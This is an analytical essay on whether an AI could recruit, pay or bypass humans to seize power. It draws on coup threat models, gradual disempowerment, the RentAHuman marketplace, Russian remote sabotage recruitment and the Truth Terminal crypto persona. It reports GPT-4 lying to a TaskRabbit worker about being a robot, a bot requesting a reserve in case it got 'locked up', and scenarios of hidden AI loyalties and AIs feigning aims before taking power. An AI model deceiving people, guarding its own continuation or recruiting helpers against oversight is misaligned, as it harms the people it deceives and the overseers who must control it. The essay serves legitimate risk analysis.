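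Social skill matters more when several people have to agree at once. Suppose a plan needs three people in the same organisation, each with a 1 in 100 chance of agreeing. All three would agree in only one organisation in a million, so an AI that tried 1,000 organisations would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of success. Trying 10,000 organisations would raise this to 1 per cent. If the AI instead became ten times as persuasive, all three would agree in one organisation in 1,000, and trying the original 1,000 organisations would give it a 63 per cent chance of success. In this example, a tenfold gain in skill raises the chance of success far more than a tenfold increase in attempts, and it does so without revealing the proposal to thousands of additional senior people.

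In reality the three wouldn't decide independently, since one who agreed might bring in the other two. A coup can also succeed with few soldiers if the rest of the army doesn't stop it. Davidson and colleagues cite Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where 10 soldiers carried out the coup of 1981. Troops may stand aside because they fear bloodshed, don't understand what is happening or think the coup has popular support.

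These examples suggest that a recruiter may need very few active helpers if everyone else expects the recruiter to win. But soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Davidson and colleagues argue that this is why such countries rarely see even an attempted coup. An AI could bribe ten soldiers without changing what the rest of the army expects, and propaganda might not change it either, because mass persuasion usually has small effects.

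### Defenders can recruit too

Governments and companies can offer people almost everything an AI can, and some things it can't, such as immunity from prosecution. If the authorities paid well for information, a recruit with doubts would have a safe and profitable way out. Police already pose as other kinds of criminal, and they could also pose as an AI looking for helpers, so people who received a real offer would have to wonder whether it was a trap. Defenders would have AIs to help them look for suspicious payments and give officials a second opinion on their usual AI adviser's advice.

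Davidson and colleagues think a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everybody had access to equally powerful AI, because actors could keep one another in check. They doubt that access will stay so equal. Training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. They also expect companies to withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public. That is sensible, but it would leave most defenders with weaker tools than the people or AIs they were defending against.

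Defenders might also recruit AIs. Bales notes that whether AI systems would join forces to seize power depends partly on whether humans can offer them anything, and on whether AIs can cooperate more easily with one another than with people. Humans could offer computing power and legal protection, at least while they controlled both. An AI that exposed a conspiracy among other AIs could do far more damage to it than a courier who knew about one parcel. The informer table doesn't apply here because copies of the same model would tend to make the same choice, so 100 million copies might include no informers or a great many. People would also have a commitment problem, since an AI would have to believe that they would keep their promise after the danger had passed.

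In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, comparable to electricity or the internet. They reject the idea of AI as something like "a separate species", and Karnofsky's comparison with skilled humans on another planet is the kind of picture they object to. If they are right, no united population of AIs will try to recruit anybody. Different people will use AI for different purposes, and most of them will want to prevent a takeover.

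Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society slowly. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, they distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Making a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion, which they think has barely begun. Slow diffusion would give banks, employers and police time to learn what AI recruitment looks like. AIs would also take longer to run enough of the economy to have much to offer recruits.

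*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. The objection is reasonable, because a slow start is weak evidence of what AI will eventually be able to do. The tools that matter for recruitment, such as agents that can send messages and make payments, have also spread faster than many other tools.

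International rivalry could make defenders more alert. A government that regarded human-level AI as a military asset would guard it against spies, and its security services would look for the suspicious contacts that a recruiter has to make. But such a government might also build its AIs a fortified site with its own power supply, to protect them from foreign attack. The government would then have given the AIs the secure base that Karnofsky's recruits were supposed to provide.

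### Coups without supporters

Davidson and colleagues worry that people who want power may soon not need human help. The objections so far hold instead that an AI would have trouble getting enough of it. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and workers can strike, so even dictators have to keep many people on their side. If AIs did these jobs, a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company could take power without persuading anyone. The danger would then come mainly from human leaders, with AIs as their workforce.

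The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders might openly build AIs that obey only them, for example by insisting that military robots follow the commander-in-chief even when his orders conflict with the law. They might give AIs secret loyalties, so that the systems appear to serve an institution but work for one person. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AIs far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

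One of their scenarios combines all three. The head of a centralised US government project gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. On the advice of an AI that only he can use, he has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, with each generation passing it on to the next. Outside testers fail to find it, and the military deploys drones and tanks that contain it. When he disagrees with the president about a war, he orders combat robots to surround the White House, so he never has to find an officer willing to betray the government.

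In another scenario, which still involves human soldiers, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This changes what soldiers expect of one another without the plotters having to recruit the rest of the army. Changing those expectations was the hardest part of the task for an AI that could only bribe soldiers individually.

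Davidson and colleagues write about AIs that surpass top human experts and can control robots that can replace soldiers. Until such systems exist, anyone planning a coup, whether a general or an AI, still needs people. Their argument therefore gives sceptics good reason to think that an AI limited to human ability would struggle today, but it is much less reassuring about the future, when AIs may no longer need human supporters.

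A coup by human leaders could also lead to an AI takeover. The authors mention that people might stage a coup with AIs that only pretended to share their aims. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AIs took power for themselves. The leader would then have been an unwitting recruit, far more valuable than any courier. The AIs wouldn't have needed to find him or win him over, because he would have come to them with his own plan and the authority to carry it out.

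### Losing influence without a recruiter

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. We influence them deliberately when we vote, strike or boycott, but also by being needed. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, and one that depends on human police has to avoid orders the police would refuse.

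AI could weaken both kinds of influence by replacing human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AIs did most of the work, people would lose much of their income, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Governments could live on taxes from AI companies, much as some oil states live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. Competition would push companies and states towards AI, because those that insisted on human workers and human decisions would fall behind.

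Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice the process and stop it. They reply that the parts of the process reinforce one another. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, for instance, but companies that profited from replacing workers would have more money to influence politics and public opinion. Lee has proposed that people should avoid putting AI in control of weapons and important infrastructure, while admitting that we may lack the discipline. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect that we will lack it, since each company or country that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage.

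*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) draws a comparison with European aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled the political system at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They lost their relative power, peacefully in many countries, even though the enormous investment required for new factories and railways might have been expected to make them more powerful. Nobody had to bribe their servants or turn their officers against them. The comparison has limits, since the aristocrats lost power to other people and many of their descendants remained comfortable. But it shows that a group can own a great deal and still lose control when an economy comes to depend on others.

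Gradual disempowerment would be a serious loss of human influence, but it need not involve a takeover. It might also make recruitment much easier. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra guessed that keeping today's AIs running takes the work of tens of millions of people. An AI that turned against humanity now would need many of them to keep working, whether or not they knew what they were supporting. As machines take over more of these jobs, fewer people will be needed. Once the number reaches thousands or hundreds, Cotra said, a small number of "coerced people or willing defectors" becomes very important. The objections about unreliable workers and informers would also weaken, because an AI that needed only ten people could choose them more carefully, watch them more closely and pay each far more.

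## Whether strangers will work for an AI that pays them

An AI could carefully choose and pay ten helpers only if ten suitable people would take its money. For several years, the best-known evidence that anyone would was a single job done for GPT-4. Before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it let testers from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examine whether GPT-4 could acquire resources on its own. In one test, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half jokingly, whether it was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution to the CAPTCHA.

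The testers did much of the work of hiring the worker, though in many retellings GPT-4 does it alone. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and carried out GPT-4's instructions on the site, because GPT-4 couldn't operate a web browser. The testers concluded that the version they examined could not yet gather resources and copy itself without help. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but any human could have thought of it, and the worker had little reason to doubt it. The test is only a single case, but it supports the view that ordinary social skill is enough to hire someone for a small task when they don't know who is asking.

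Agents can now operate browsers themselves, and since 2026 there has been a marketplace where they can look for people to hire.

### A marketplace for AI employers

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened the website RentAHuman on 1 February 2026. An employer posts a listing with a task, a price and the number of workers wanted. People apply, and the site holds the money until the employer approves the work. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that 130 people had signed up by the first morning and well over 100,000 a few days later. The homepage read "AI needs your body", so they presumably expected to work for software.

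The most detailed study of the site, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), covers its first weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings that were public on the afternoon of 20 February, the oldest of them from 5 February. Two people independently read each listing and marked whether it raised a security concern. They discussed the 24 listings they disagreed about and treated a listing as harmless if they still couldn't agree.

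Pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, excluding two joke listings at around $1 million. The median was $25, and more than a third of the listings paid under $10. Over 90 per cent of the tasks could be done remotely, although the site advertises workers' physical presence.

Employers can use RentAHuman through a web browser or connect a program to it directly. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings were posted by direct connection, 47 through a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and 52 with keys that let any program post. The site labelled the employer "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted by direct connection, so workers had no reliable way to tell what kind of employer had posted a job.

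A programmatic channel also doesn't show that an AI decided it needed a human. Listings arrive the same way when a person writes a short script that posts 20 jobs, or tells an AI agent exactly what to post and approves each listing. The study does have good evidence that software did much of the posting. One account put up 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, under three different names, one of which was "Claude". Many listings reused the same wording. The submission address in some listings was one that, on any computer, refers to that same computer. A person would be unlikely to write that by hand, but workers who followed the link would have reached their own machines, so at least part of this automated process probably didn't work.

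Mehta and Deshkumar call their figure of 99 a lower bound because a program can also operate an ordinary browser and look like a person. This is correct for the number of listings that software posted, but the study gives no lower bound for the number where an AI decided on its own to hire somebody.

A few listings look more like an AI's own idea. An account that appeared to belong to a coding assistant posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without the developer knowing. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and 31 people applied. A third posted a job delivering a cold drink to a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. A person having fun with a new website could also have posted any of these, and the researchers say they can't rule out a human operator.

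### Many applicants, few jobs

Workers seem to have filled few of the places on offer. The study reports that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4 per cent, were at least partly filled, but this can't be right, because it also counts 168 listings as still open and 50 as cancelled, which leaves only 85. The number 295 seems to refer to workers, since the study attributes 194 of the 295 to nine listings. Many listings sought dozens or hundreds of people, and together they offered 12,049 places. If workers filled 295 of those, the rate was 2.4 per cent. A table elsewhere in the study puts it at 0.8 per cent.

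The number of applications is uncertain too. The text gives 50,953, but the table breaking them down by channel gives 29,953. The smaller figure is more likely correct, since it is the sum of the three channels and fits the percentages beside it. Even with that figure, there were about 100 applications for every filled place.

The earlier recruitment calculations used an invented rate of 1 person in 10,000 agreeing. On RentAHuman, people submitted about one application for every 19 listing views. The two rates aren't comparable, because everybody on RentAHuman had come looking for work and one person could view many listings. But they show that recruitment is much easier when willing people come to the recruiter, so an AI that advertises on a job site doesn't need to hold a million conversations to find 100 couriers.

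Listings posted through programmatic channels drew applications on 4.8 per cent of views, close to the 5.5 per cent for listings posted through browsers. Workers couldn't see which channel a listing had come through, so the similar rates don't show whether they mind working for an AI.

Later figures show the same imbalance between workers and work. In March Becher reported more than 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 active listings, and Tani told her that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. That is less than one job for every 100 registered workers. The number of listings may be too high, because the site may have been counting places instead. In February its homepage advertised "12,049 total bounties", exactly the number of places that Mehta and Deshkumar found in just 303 listings.

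YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, searched the site again on 31 May and found 980 listings, plus one on a competing site. Employers had already cancelled 531 of the 981. After removing advertisements and other entries that weren't tasks, 779 remained. Of these, 676 were labelled on the sites as coming from humans, 72 from an agent or bot, and 31 from "other". The 72 came from only 20 displayed names. These labels are no more reliable than those in February, since employers can choose their own and nobody checks them. But Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents", and he has no obvious reason to play down the role of AIs.

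Competing sites did worse. In August YeckehZaare found no open listings on one and four on another.

By December, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no number of completed jobs. Some of those profiles may not be real people. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, describes an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. According to the post, a researcher downloaded 500,000 profiles in February and found that more than 400,000 were duplicates. All the downloaded profiles showed zero bookings. This conflicts with Tani's figure of 5,500 jobs, unless the bookings column left out work that people got by answering listings. Reporters have since confirmed a few paid jobs, but nobody outside the company has verified anything close to 5,500.

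RentAHuman seems to be short of employers, especially AI ones. Plenty of people are willing to do small paid jobs there, knowing that their employer may be an AI. But signing up is free, and some people did it out of curiosity, so the number of profiles is a poor guide to how many would turn up for work.

### What the work is like

Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, offered $70 for somebody to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job," and somebody did it. The sign was untrue, because Weiler had organised it all himself (Parolari, 2026, *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*). Futurism's *Liberation Day* says holding signs in public has become the site's standard job, and compares the site to a platform for marketing stunts.

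An odder listing, in Porto, offered €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. It gave no reason, and Pérez Colomé reports that somebody did it. Lee's doubt that people would help an AI without knowing why may be justified for the engineers he had in mind, but €9 was enough to get someone to do ten minutes of harmless walking.

Workers often get much less than that. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises two days that Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, spent on the site in February. He lowered his rate to $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, and got no reply. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages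 within 24 hours and then an email, which he found off-putting. Finally, he took a taxi to collect flyers to put up for 50 cents each. The contact changed the meeting place during the ride, and when he arrived, the flyers weren't ready.

Rogers earned nothing, and every task turned out to be advertising for an AI company. According to Becher, he also found that human founders were closely directing the supposedly independent bots. The agent could keep messaging him at almost no cost, but each message made him less inclined to take the job. This is weak evidence against assuming that more messages bring more recruits.

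Other workers told reporters that they received few offers or had trouble getting paid. One of the researchers who studied the February listings applied for a job that required following an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the employer never accepted his application or paid him. Of the 37 listings marked "completed" in that study, 35 showed no places filled. The researchers suspect that employers were collecting free work, though some may have closed listings they no longer needed.

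An AI that cheated its workers in this way would save money for a while, but the workers would learn not to trust AI employers. It would then be harder for the AI to get anyone to accept a promise in place of cash.

### How employers check the work

An employer who can't visit the workplace has a severe principal-agent problem, and listings on RentAHuman show how employers there deal with it. YeckehZaare had two people read all 981 listings and record what proof each one asked for. Among the 779 real tasks, 37 per cent required a photo, 27 per cent a video and 31 per cent proof of the worker's identity. About 19 per cent involved repeated checks over time.

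Employers labelled as agents or bots asked for photos in 57 per cent of their listings, compared with 35 per cent for employers labelled human. They asked for action in the physical world in 75 per cent, compared with 45 per cent. They also appeared to monitor workers more than twice as often, but that difference depended heavily on one name. After YeckehZaare removed it, the agents monitored workers less often than the humans did. The 72 listings came from only 20 names, so he treats all such differences as ideas for a future study.

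Photos and receipts can show that a sign was on a certain corner, but not that an accountant did an honest job or that a caretaker hasn't copied the keys. Checking work this way favours short tasks with visible results. Liteplo says the jobs are basic for now because the company is concentrating on "tasks anyone can do". He adds that people also post skilled work such as photography and software testing. Photographs and lists of software faults are also fairly easy to check.

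### Offers that ought to look suspicious

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the listings that worried them into six kinds of abuse, including fraud with online accounts, impersonation, fake social media engagement and gathering information about places or organisations. Some of these listings attracted 70 to 90 applications, compared with a median of 29 for the whole site. So a dubious task doesn't necessarily drive applicants away. However, some applicants may not have understood what they were applying for, and those who did may not have gone on to do it.

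It is unclear how many listings were abusive. The six kinds of abuse add up to 35 listings, but the researchers count 51 when they test ways of screening for abuse. They also define abuse broadly. They count the man with the cold drink in Barcelona, and an automated series of jobs that asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. They reason that someone with bad intentions could use similar errands, but that reasoning applies to nearly any errand. By the higher count, about 17 per cent of listings were abusive. They cite earlier research that found around 30 per cent on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for human employers, so AI employers haven't obviously made things worse.

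The library calls were probably harmless, but they show the position an unwitting recruit would be in. Each worker saw one reasonable request and couldn't see what the answers were for. If the employer had wanted something sinister, each call might have looked the same.

Seven simple screening rules caught all 51 abusive listings and wrongly flagged only one other. Screening would be harder in practice, because the researchers wrote the rules after deciding which listings were abusive. New employers would use different wording, and some would try to get round the rules. Still, the result suggests that the site was making very little effort to screen listings in February. A marketplace that screens listings and records who pays for them could also help the authorities find an AI that was hiring people without permission.

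### AI managers and the people behind them

Some companies have put an AI in charge of staff. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon Labs employees to fill the shelves. It lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts, and a recruiter that easy to persuade would have trouble with dishonest recruits.

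In 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco to run. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. This shows that people will accept regular work under an AI manager, not just one-off tasks. But Andon Labs had arranged the lease and legally employed the workers, so the workers didn't have to rely on Luna for their wages. They could also have checked any alarming instruction with the humans who ran the company.

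Volunteers have also turned out for AIs, though in small numbers. In the AI Village, a project in which AI agents share a group chat and each have a computer, the organisers told four agents in 2025 to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. The agents publicised an event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came. Members of the public could give the agents advice in the chat, and a human volunteer hosted the event. The guests knew that AIs had organised it, which is probably why most of them came. That novelty will wear off, and it would be a poor way to recruit people for anything dull or risky.

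In all these cases a person or company supplied what the AI couldn't legally have. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman, explains that an AI agent has no legal identity, so when one "hires" a worker, the contract has to belong to someone else, such as the developer, the account owner or the platform. The lawyer found that payments went through ordinary cards and bank transfers, and the site refused him work because of the country he lived in. Becher had reported in March that workers could also receive cryptocurrency, which doesn't need a bank.

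This dependence is an obstacle to an AI acting behind its developer's back, because the account holder can stop the payments and the police can find the account holder. The obstacle is weaker if the AI has one human partner who will sign for things in their own name, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Parolari notes that RentAHuman's documentation allows for a person to supervise the agent and approve payments. A partner could formally fill that role while approving everything without looking.

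### Recruiters who stay abroad

The jobs on RentAHuman are mostly legal and low-risk, so the closest evidence about serious crimes comes from human recruiters who never meet the people they pay. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have accused Russian intelligence services of hiring strangers through messaging apps to commit arson and vandalism. Many recruits had no training and no connection with Russia, and some were teenagers. Such a recruit sees only an account that sends text and money, and an AI could run an account that looks exactly the same.

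The sums are small for the risk involved. Lithuanian prosecutors said that two young Ukrainians were promised €10,000 and a used BMW for setting fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024. One, who was 17 at the time, received more than three years in prison. In Poland, police arrested a Ukrainian man who had agreed to burn down a paint factory in Wrocław for about $4,000. He had not yet set the fire, but a court sentenced him to eight years.

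In one British case, the attack succeeded but the recruiter couldn't control when it happened. Dylan Earl, a 21-year-old who had made contact with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, arranged a fire in March 2024 at a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He was keen, and he found further recruits without anyone having to meet them. But his contact complained that he had acted too early and without approval, and said it would be impossible to pay him for the fire. Once he had acted, his employer had no need to pay him. Earl was sentenced to 17 years in 2025, and several of the people he had recruited also went to prison.

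Ukraine's security service said in 2025 that it had arrested more than 700 people since the start of 2024 for spying, arson or bomb plots on Russian instructions. About a quarter were minors. These figures show that a remote recruiter can find hundreds of people for serious crimes in a country at war with the recruiter. We can't tell what share of recruits are arrested, because nobody knows how many accepted an offer and were never caught, or took the money and did nothing. It is also hard to calculate how often the attacks fail, since a failed plot may never reach a court or a newspaper.

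Russia can keep recruiting after its recruits are caught, because arresting an arsonist in Vilnius does nothing to the officer in Moscow who hired him. An AI on a company's servers in California doesn't have that protection, since the company could switch it off if investigators traced the messages to it. An AI that had copied itself somewhere beyond the investigators' reach would be in a position more like Russia's, but it would already have solved the problem that Karnofsky's recruits were meant to solve.

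The recruiters in these cases are also intelligence services with a state's money and years of experience. They didn't need superhuman social skill, which supports the argument that an AI wouldn't either. But their money mostly bought fires, graffiti and fear, and none of this has given Russia control of a European government.

### What money can buy

Low pay and unreliable workers matter little if a job is cheap to repeat. Suppose a plan consists of 20 errands, and each worker has a 90 per cent chance of doing the errand properly. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If the AI gives each errand to two people who work independently, each errand has a 99 per cent chance of getting done, and the chance that all 20 get done rises to about 82 per cent. At RentAHuman's median price, the second set of workers would cost another $500, a small fraction of the money that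 the AI persona Truth Terminal attracted in 2024.

Hiring several people for the same job doesn't help when a bad worker can do lasting harm. If two people each hold the keys to a data centre, either one could rob the AI or report it. The calculation also assumes that the AI can tell which errands succeeded and that somebody has correctly divided the plan into errands, which is often the hardest part of a large project.

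The evidence suggests that strangers will do small tasks for an employer they know nothing about, such as holding a sign, making a phone call or walking in circles, and that a few will commit serious crimes for a few thousand euros. An AI with ordinary social skill could probably hire thousands of them if it had the money and a way to pay. Far fewer people have worked for an AI acting on its own initiative than the publicity suggests, but this seems to be because few AIs have had projects of their own, not because people are unwilling to help.

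Nobody has yet shown that an AI can pay people to look after something valuable for years without its developer's backing, to keep a secret when the police offer a reward, or to cooperate when they are officials with careers to lose. Andon Labs' shop comes closest to lasting employment, but a company backed it. The saboteurs come closest to dangerous work, but court records describe many who acted at the wrong time, got caught or were never paid. For the jobs that matter most in a takeover, an AI would want helpers who keep working when the pay is late and nobody is checking, and paying €9 a task is unlikely to attract many people like that.

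## The AI persona that attracted cryptocurrency in 2024

An AI that hires people at €9 a task needs a source of money, and the AIs in the previous section were mostly spending what a person or company had given them. The best-known case of an AI attracting its own money is Truth Terminal, an AI persona on X (formerly Twitter). An investor sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024, and that October a cryptocurrency based on its jokes made it a millionaire on paper. Some people who worry about AI takeover treat the episode as a warning, while others think its human creator simply told a good story.

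### An obscene joke and a grant

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, built Truth Terminal from Llama 70b, a language model that Meta lets anyone download and modify. He had earlier set up Infinite Backrooms, a website where copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus talked to each other without human involvement. The experiments produced a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey then trained Llama further on his own conversations with Claude. The extra text came to only about 500 megabytes, according to Agnew's interview with him, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. The resulting character told crude jokes, mused about its own existence and preached the goatse religion.

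The account began posting in mid-June 2024. Lazar (2024) explains in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that although Ayrey described it as free to post whatever it produced, he filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. The news site The Information reports that the account had a few dozen followers when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen started joking with it.

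In their public exchange, Truth Terminal asked Andreessen for $10,000 to $15,000 for changes to the model and $20,000 to $30,000 as a reserve in case it got "locked up" or could no longer earn, according to Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. It also proposed launching a token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. On 9 July (the date given in Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*), Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin, without conditions, to a wallet address the account had posted.

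Truth Terminal posted that it would spend the money on computing, a chat server and improving its abilities, and would "pay some humans to help me out". Several apparently human accounts replied to ask for work, according to Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that an employee of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offered to help it set up a secure wallet. Truth Terminal hadn't approached any of these people individually. They had seen a funny account with money and contacted it, much as workers on RentAHuman apply to listings.

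It is unclear whether any of them got a job. The only purchase Andreessen later described on his podcast was from Ayrey himself, who received $1,000 for building a tool that let the model make images (translated transcript in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT*, 2024). When Know Your Meme asked the bot about its plans for the money, it replied that it would make Ayrey sing silly songs and then get him elected prime minister of New Zealand, and that this was more likely than not to succeed.

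### A coin that strangers made

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency whose price depends on a joke or trend rather than any product or income. Anyone can create one in a few clicks on the website Pump.fun. In October 2024 somebody launched a memecoin in honour of Fi, another AI account on X. It didn't take off, but traders looking for the next trend to bet on noticed that Fi had exchanged posts with Truth Terminal. Around 10 October an anonymous person created Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, inspired by Truth Terminal's religion. An X user asked Truth Terminal for a wallet address so that people could send it some of the new coins, and it posted one.

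Squiffs reports that traders who had already bought GOAT then coaxed the bot into talking about it until it posted an endorsement. By the time Squiffs wrote, the total value of all GOAT had risen from $4,000 to $19 million. It passed $500 million within ten days. Later that autumn it peaked at more than $1.3 billion, according to Griffin (2025) in *Psychopathic Truth Terminal AI Bot joins friends in new experiment*.

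Ayrey denied that he or the bot had created GOAT, though Lazar recalls that Ayrey had signalled in August that he planned something similar. Andreessen said that neither he nor his firm had any connection with the coin. In *Truth Terminal* (2024), Horowitz and Andreessen, the firm's two founders, credit the grant with sparking the bot's ambition to launch a token. But the bot had already pitched a token to Andreessen while asking for the grant, and a stranger launched the coin without needing the grant.

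Lazar put the bot's holding at about 1.93 million GOAT, roughly 0.2 per cent of the total supply of about a billion. Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million. The table multiplies both holdings by the quoted price at different times, assuming the holdings stayed the same.

| Time | Price of one GOAT | All GOAT | The bot's 1.93 million | Ayrey's 1.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $520 million | $1.0 million | $0.65 million |
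| High point before 25 October | $0.85 | $850 million | $1.6 million | $1.1 million |
| 25 October 2024 | $0.70 | $700 million | $1.4 million | $0.9 million |
| Peak, late 2024 | about $1.30 | $1.3 billion | $2.5 million | $1.6 million |
| Late January 2025 | $0.32 | $320 million | $0.6 million | $0.4 million |

The last price comes from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. By then GOAT had lost about three quarters of its peak value.

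The bot also received other coins, including Fartcoin, which strangers had likewise launched around its posts. Fartcoin soon mattered far more to the bot's finances than GOAT did. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) credits Fartcoin with first taking the bot's wealth past a million dollars, whereas Lazar credits GOAT.

### Selling a coin that few people want to buy

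The total value of a coin is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins, but the latest price may come from a very small trade. A large holder can learn little from that price about what they would get by selling everything.

Many new coins trade through pools. In the simplest kind, a program holds a stock of the coin and a stock of some other currency, and sets the price so that the two amounts multiplied together stay constant. Suppose the pool holds *x* coins and somebody sells *s* coins to it. Ignoring fees, the seller receives this share of the quoted value:

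share received = x / (x + s)

If the bot had sold its 1.93 million GOAT to a pool holding 10 million, it would have received about 84 per cent of the quoted value. With only a million coins in the pool, it would have received 34 per cent, and the sale would have cut the price by 88 per cent. Someone who sold half of all GOAT to the larger pool would have received about 2 per cent. These pool sizes are invented, and new buyers may arrive during a sale, but the owners of a coin valued at $500 million couldn't sell all their holdings for anything close to that amount.

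The bot held only a small share of all GOAT, which made its holding easier to sell. In late October, Lazar thought the coin was traded enough for the bot to sell a good part of its holding without moving the price. Its first million was therefore closer to real money than the hundreds of millions in the headlines.

In January 2025 Ayrey arranged a much bigger sale. He and a committee that managed Truth Terminal's finances wanted to sell some of its Fartcoin without disrupting the market, so they accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer who agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the price. The sale went through on 21 January, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, put its value at $25 million and reported that Fartcoin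 fell 13 per cent in the day after the news broke. There were about a billion Fartcoins, priced at over a dollar each, so the fall reduced their total market value by roughly $200 million, around eight times the amount sold. Traders may have had other reasons to sell that day.

If Amaral's figure is right, jokes brought the wallet $25 million, 500 times Andreessen's grant. At RentAHuman's median price of $25, that would pay for a million errands. The timing was also good, since by 2026 Fartcoin had fallen 92 per cent from its high of $2.48, to around 20 cents, according to *What Is Fartcoin?* (Rabbit, 2026).

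Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT, which Ayrey said Truth Terminal would hold for the long term. GOAT rose 16 per cent on the news. An admired owner can thus raise the value of what it already holds by buying more, though the gain may disappear when it tries to sell.

Ayrey announced at the same time that Truth Terminal had a foundation to hold its wallets and intellectual property. He said it could afford to hire a team, give grants and buy computer chips. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* says the foundation is a non-profit called the Truth Collective. Six months after the bot posted about paying humans, an organisation could pay them in its name. People have run the organisation so far. Ayrey called it a short-term arrangement on the way to making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity, and he had written in October that he planned to give the bot legal authority over its wallet.

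### Who was deciding

Ayrey did much more than start the program. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and picks among the likely ones, so the same opening can lead to many different posts. Ayrey told Agnew that he explored these branches, picked out the striking parts and steered towards whatever was new. This selection makes a model look funnier than it is, so Truth Terminal's charm came partly from Ayrey's taste. If one in ten of a model's continuations were funny, someone choosing from 20 would find at least one funny one about 88 per cent of the time.

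He doesn't seem to have picked the coin in this way. When followers complained about the constant promotion, he replied that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions. Traders were persuading the bot by filling its incoming messages with talk of coins, which the model then continued. The Information's report that the bot promoted GOAT without prompting from Ayrey is therefore consistent with Squiffs's report that traders had talked it into doing so.

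Entrepreneurs and influencers kept trying to steer the bot towards their own projects, which Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* describes as a kind of "AI theater". Others tried to trick it into sending them its money, but Lazar points out that this was futile because the bot could act only through Ayrey. Human control probably helped Truth Terminal keep its money, since an impressionable bot with its own wallet could have quickly lost everything. The version of Claude that ran a shop, for example, let customers talk it into discounts.

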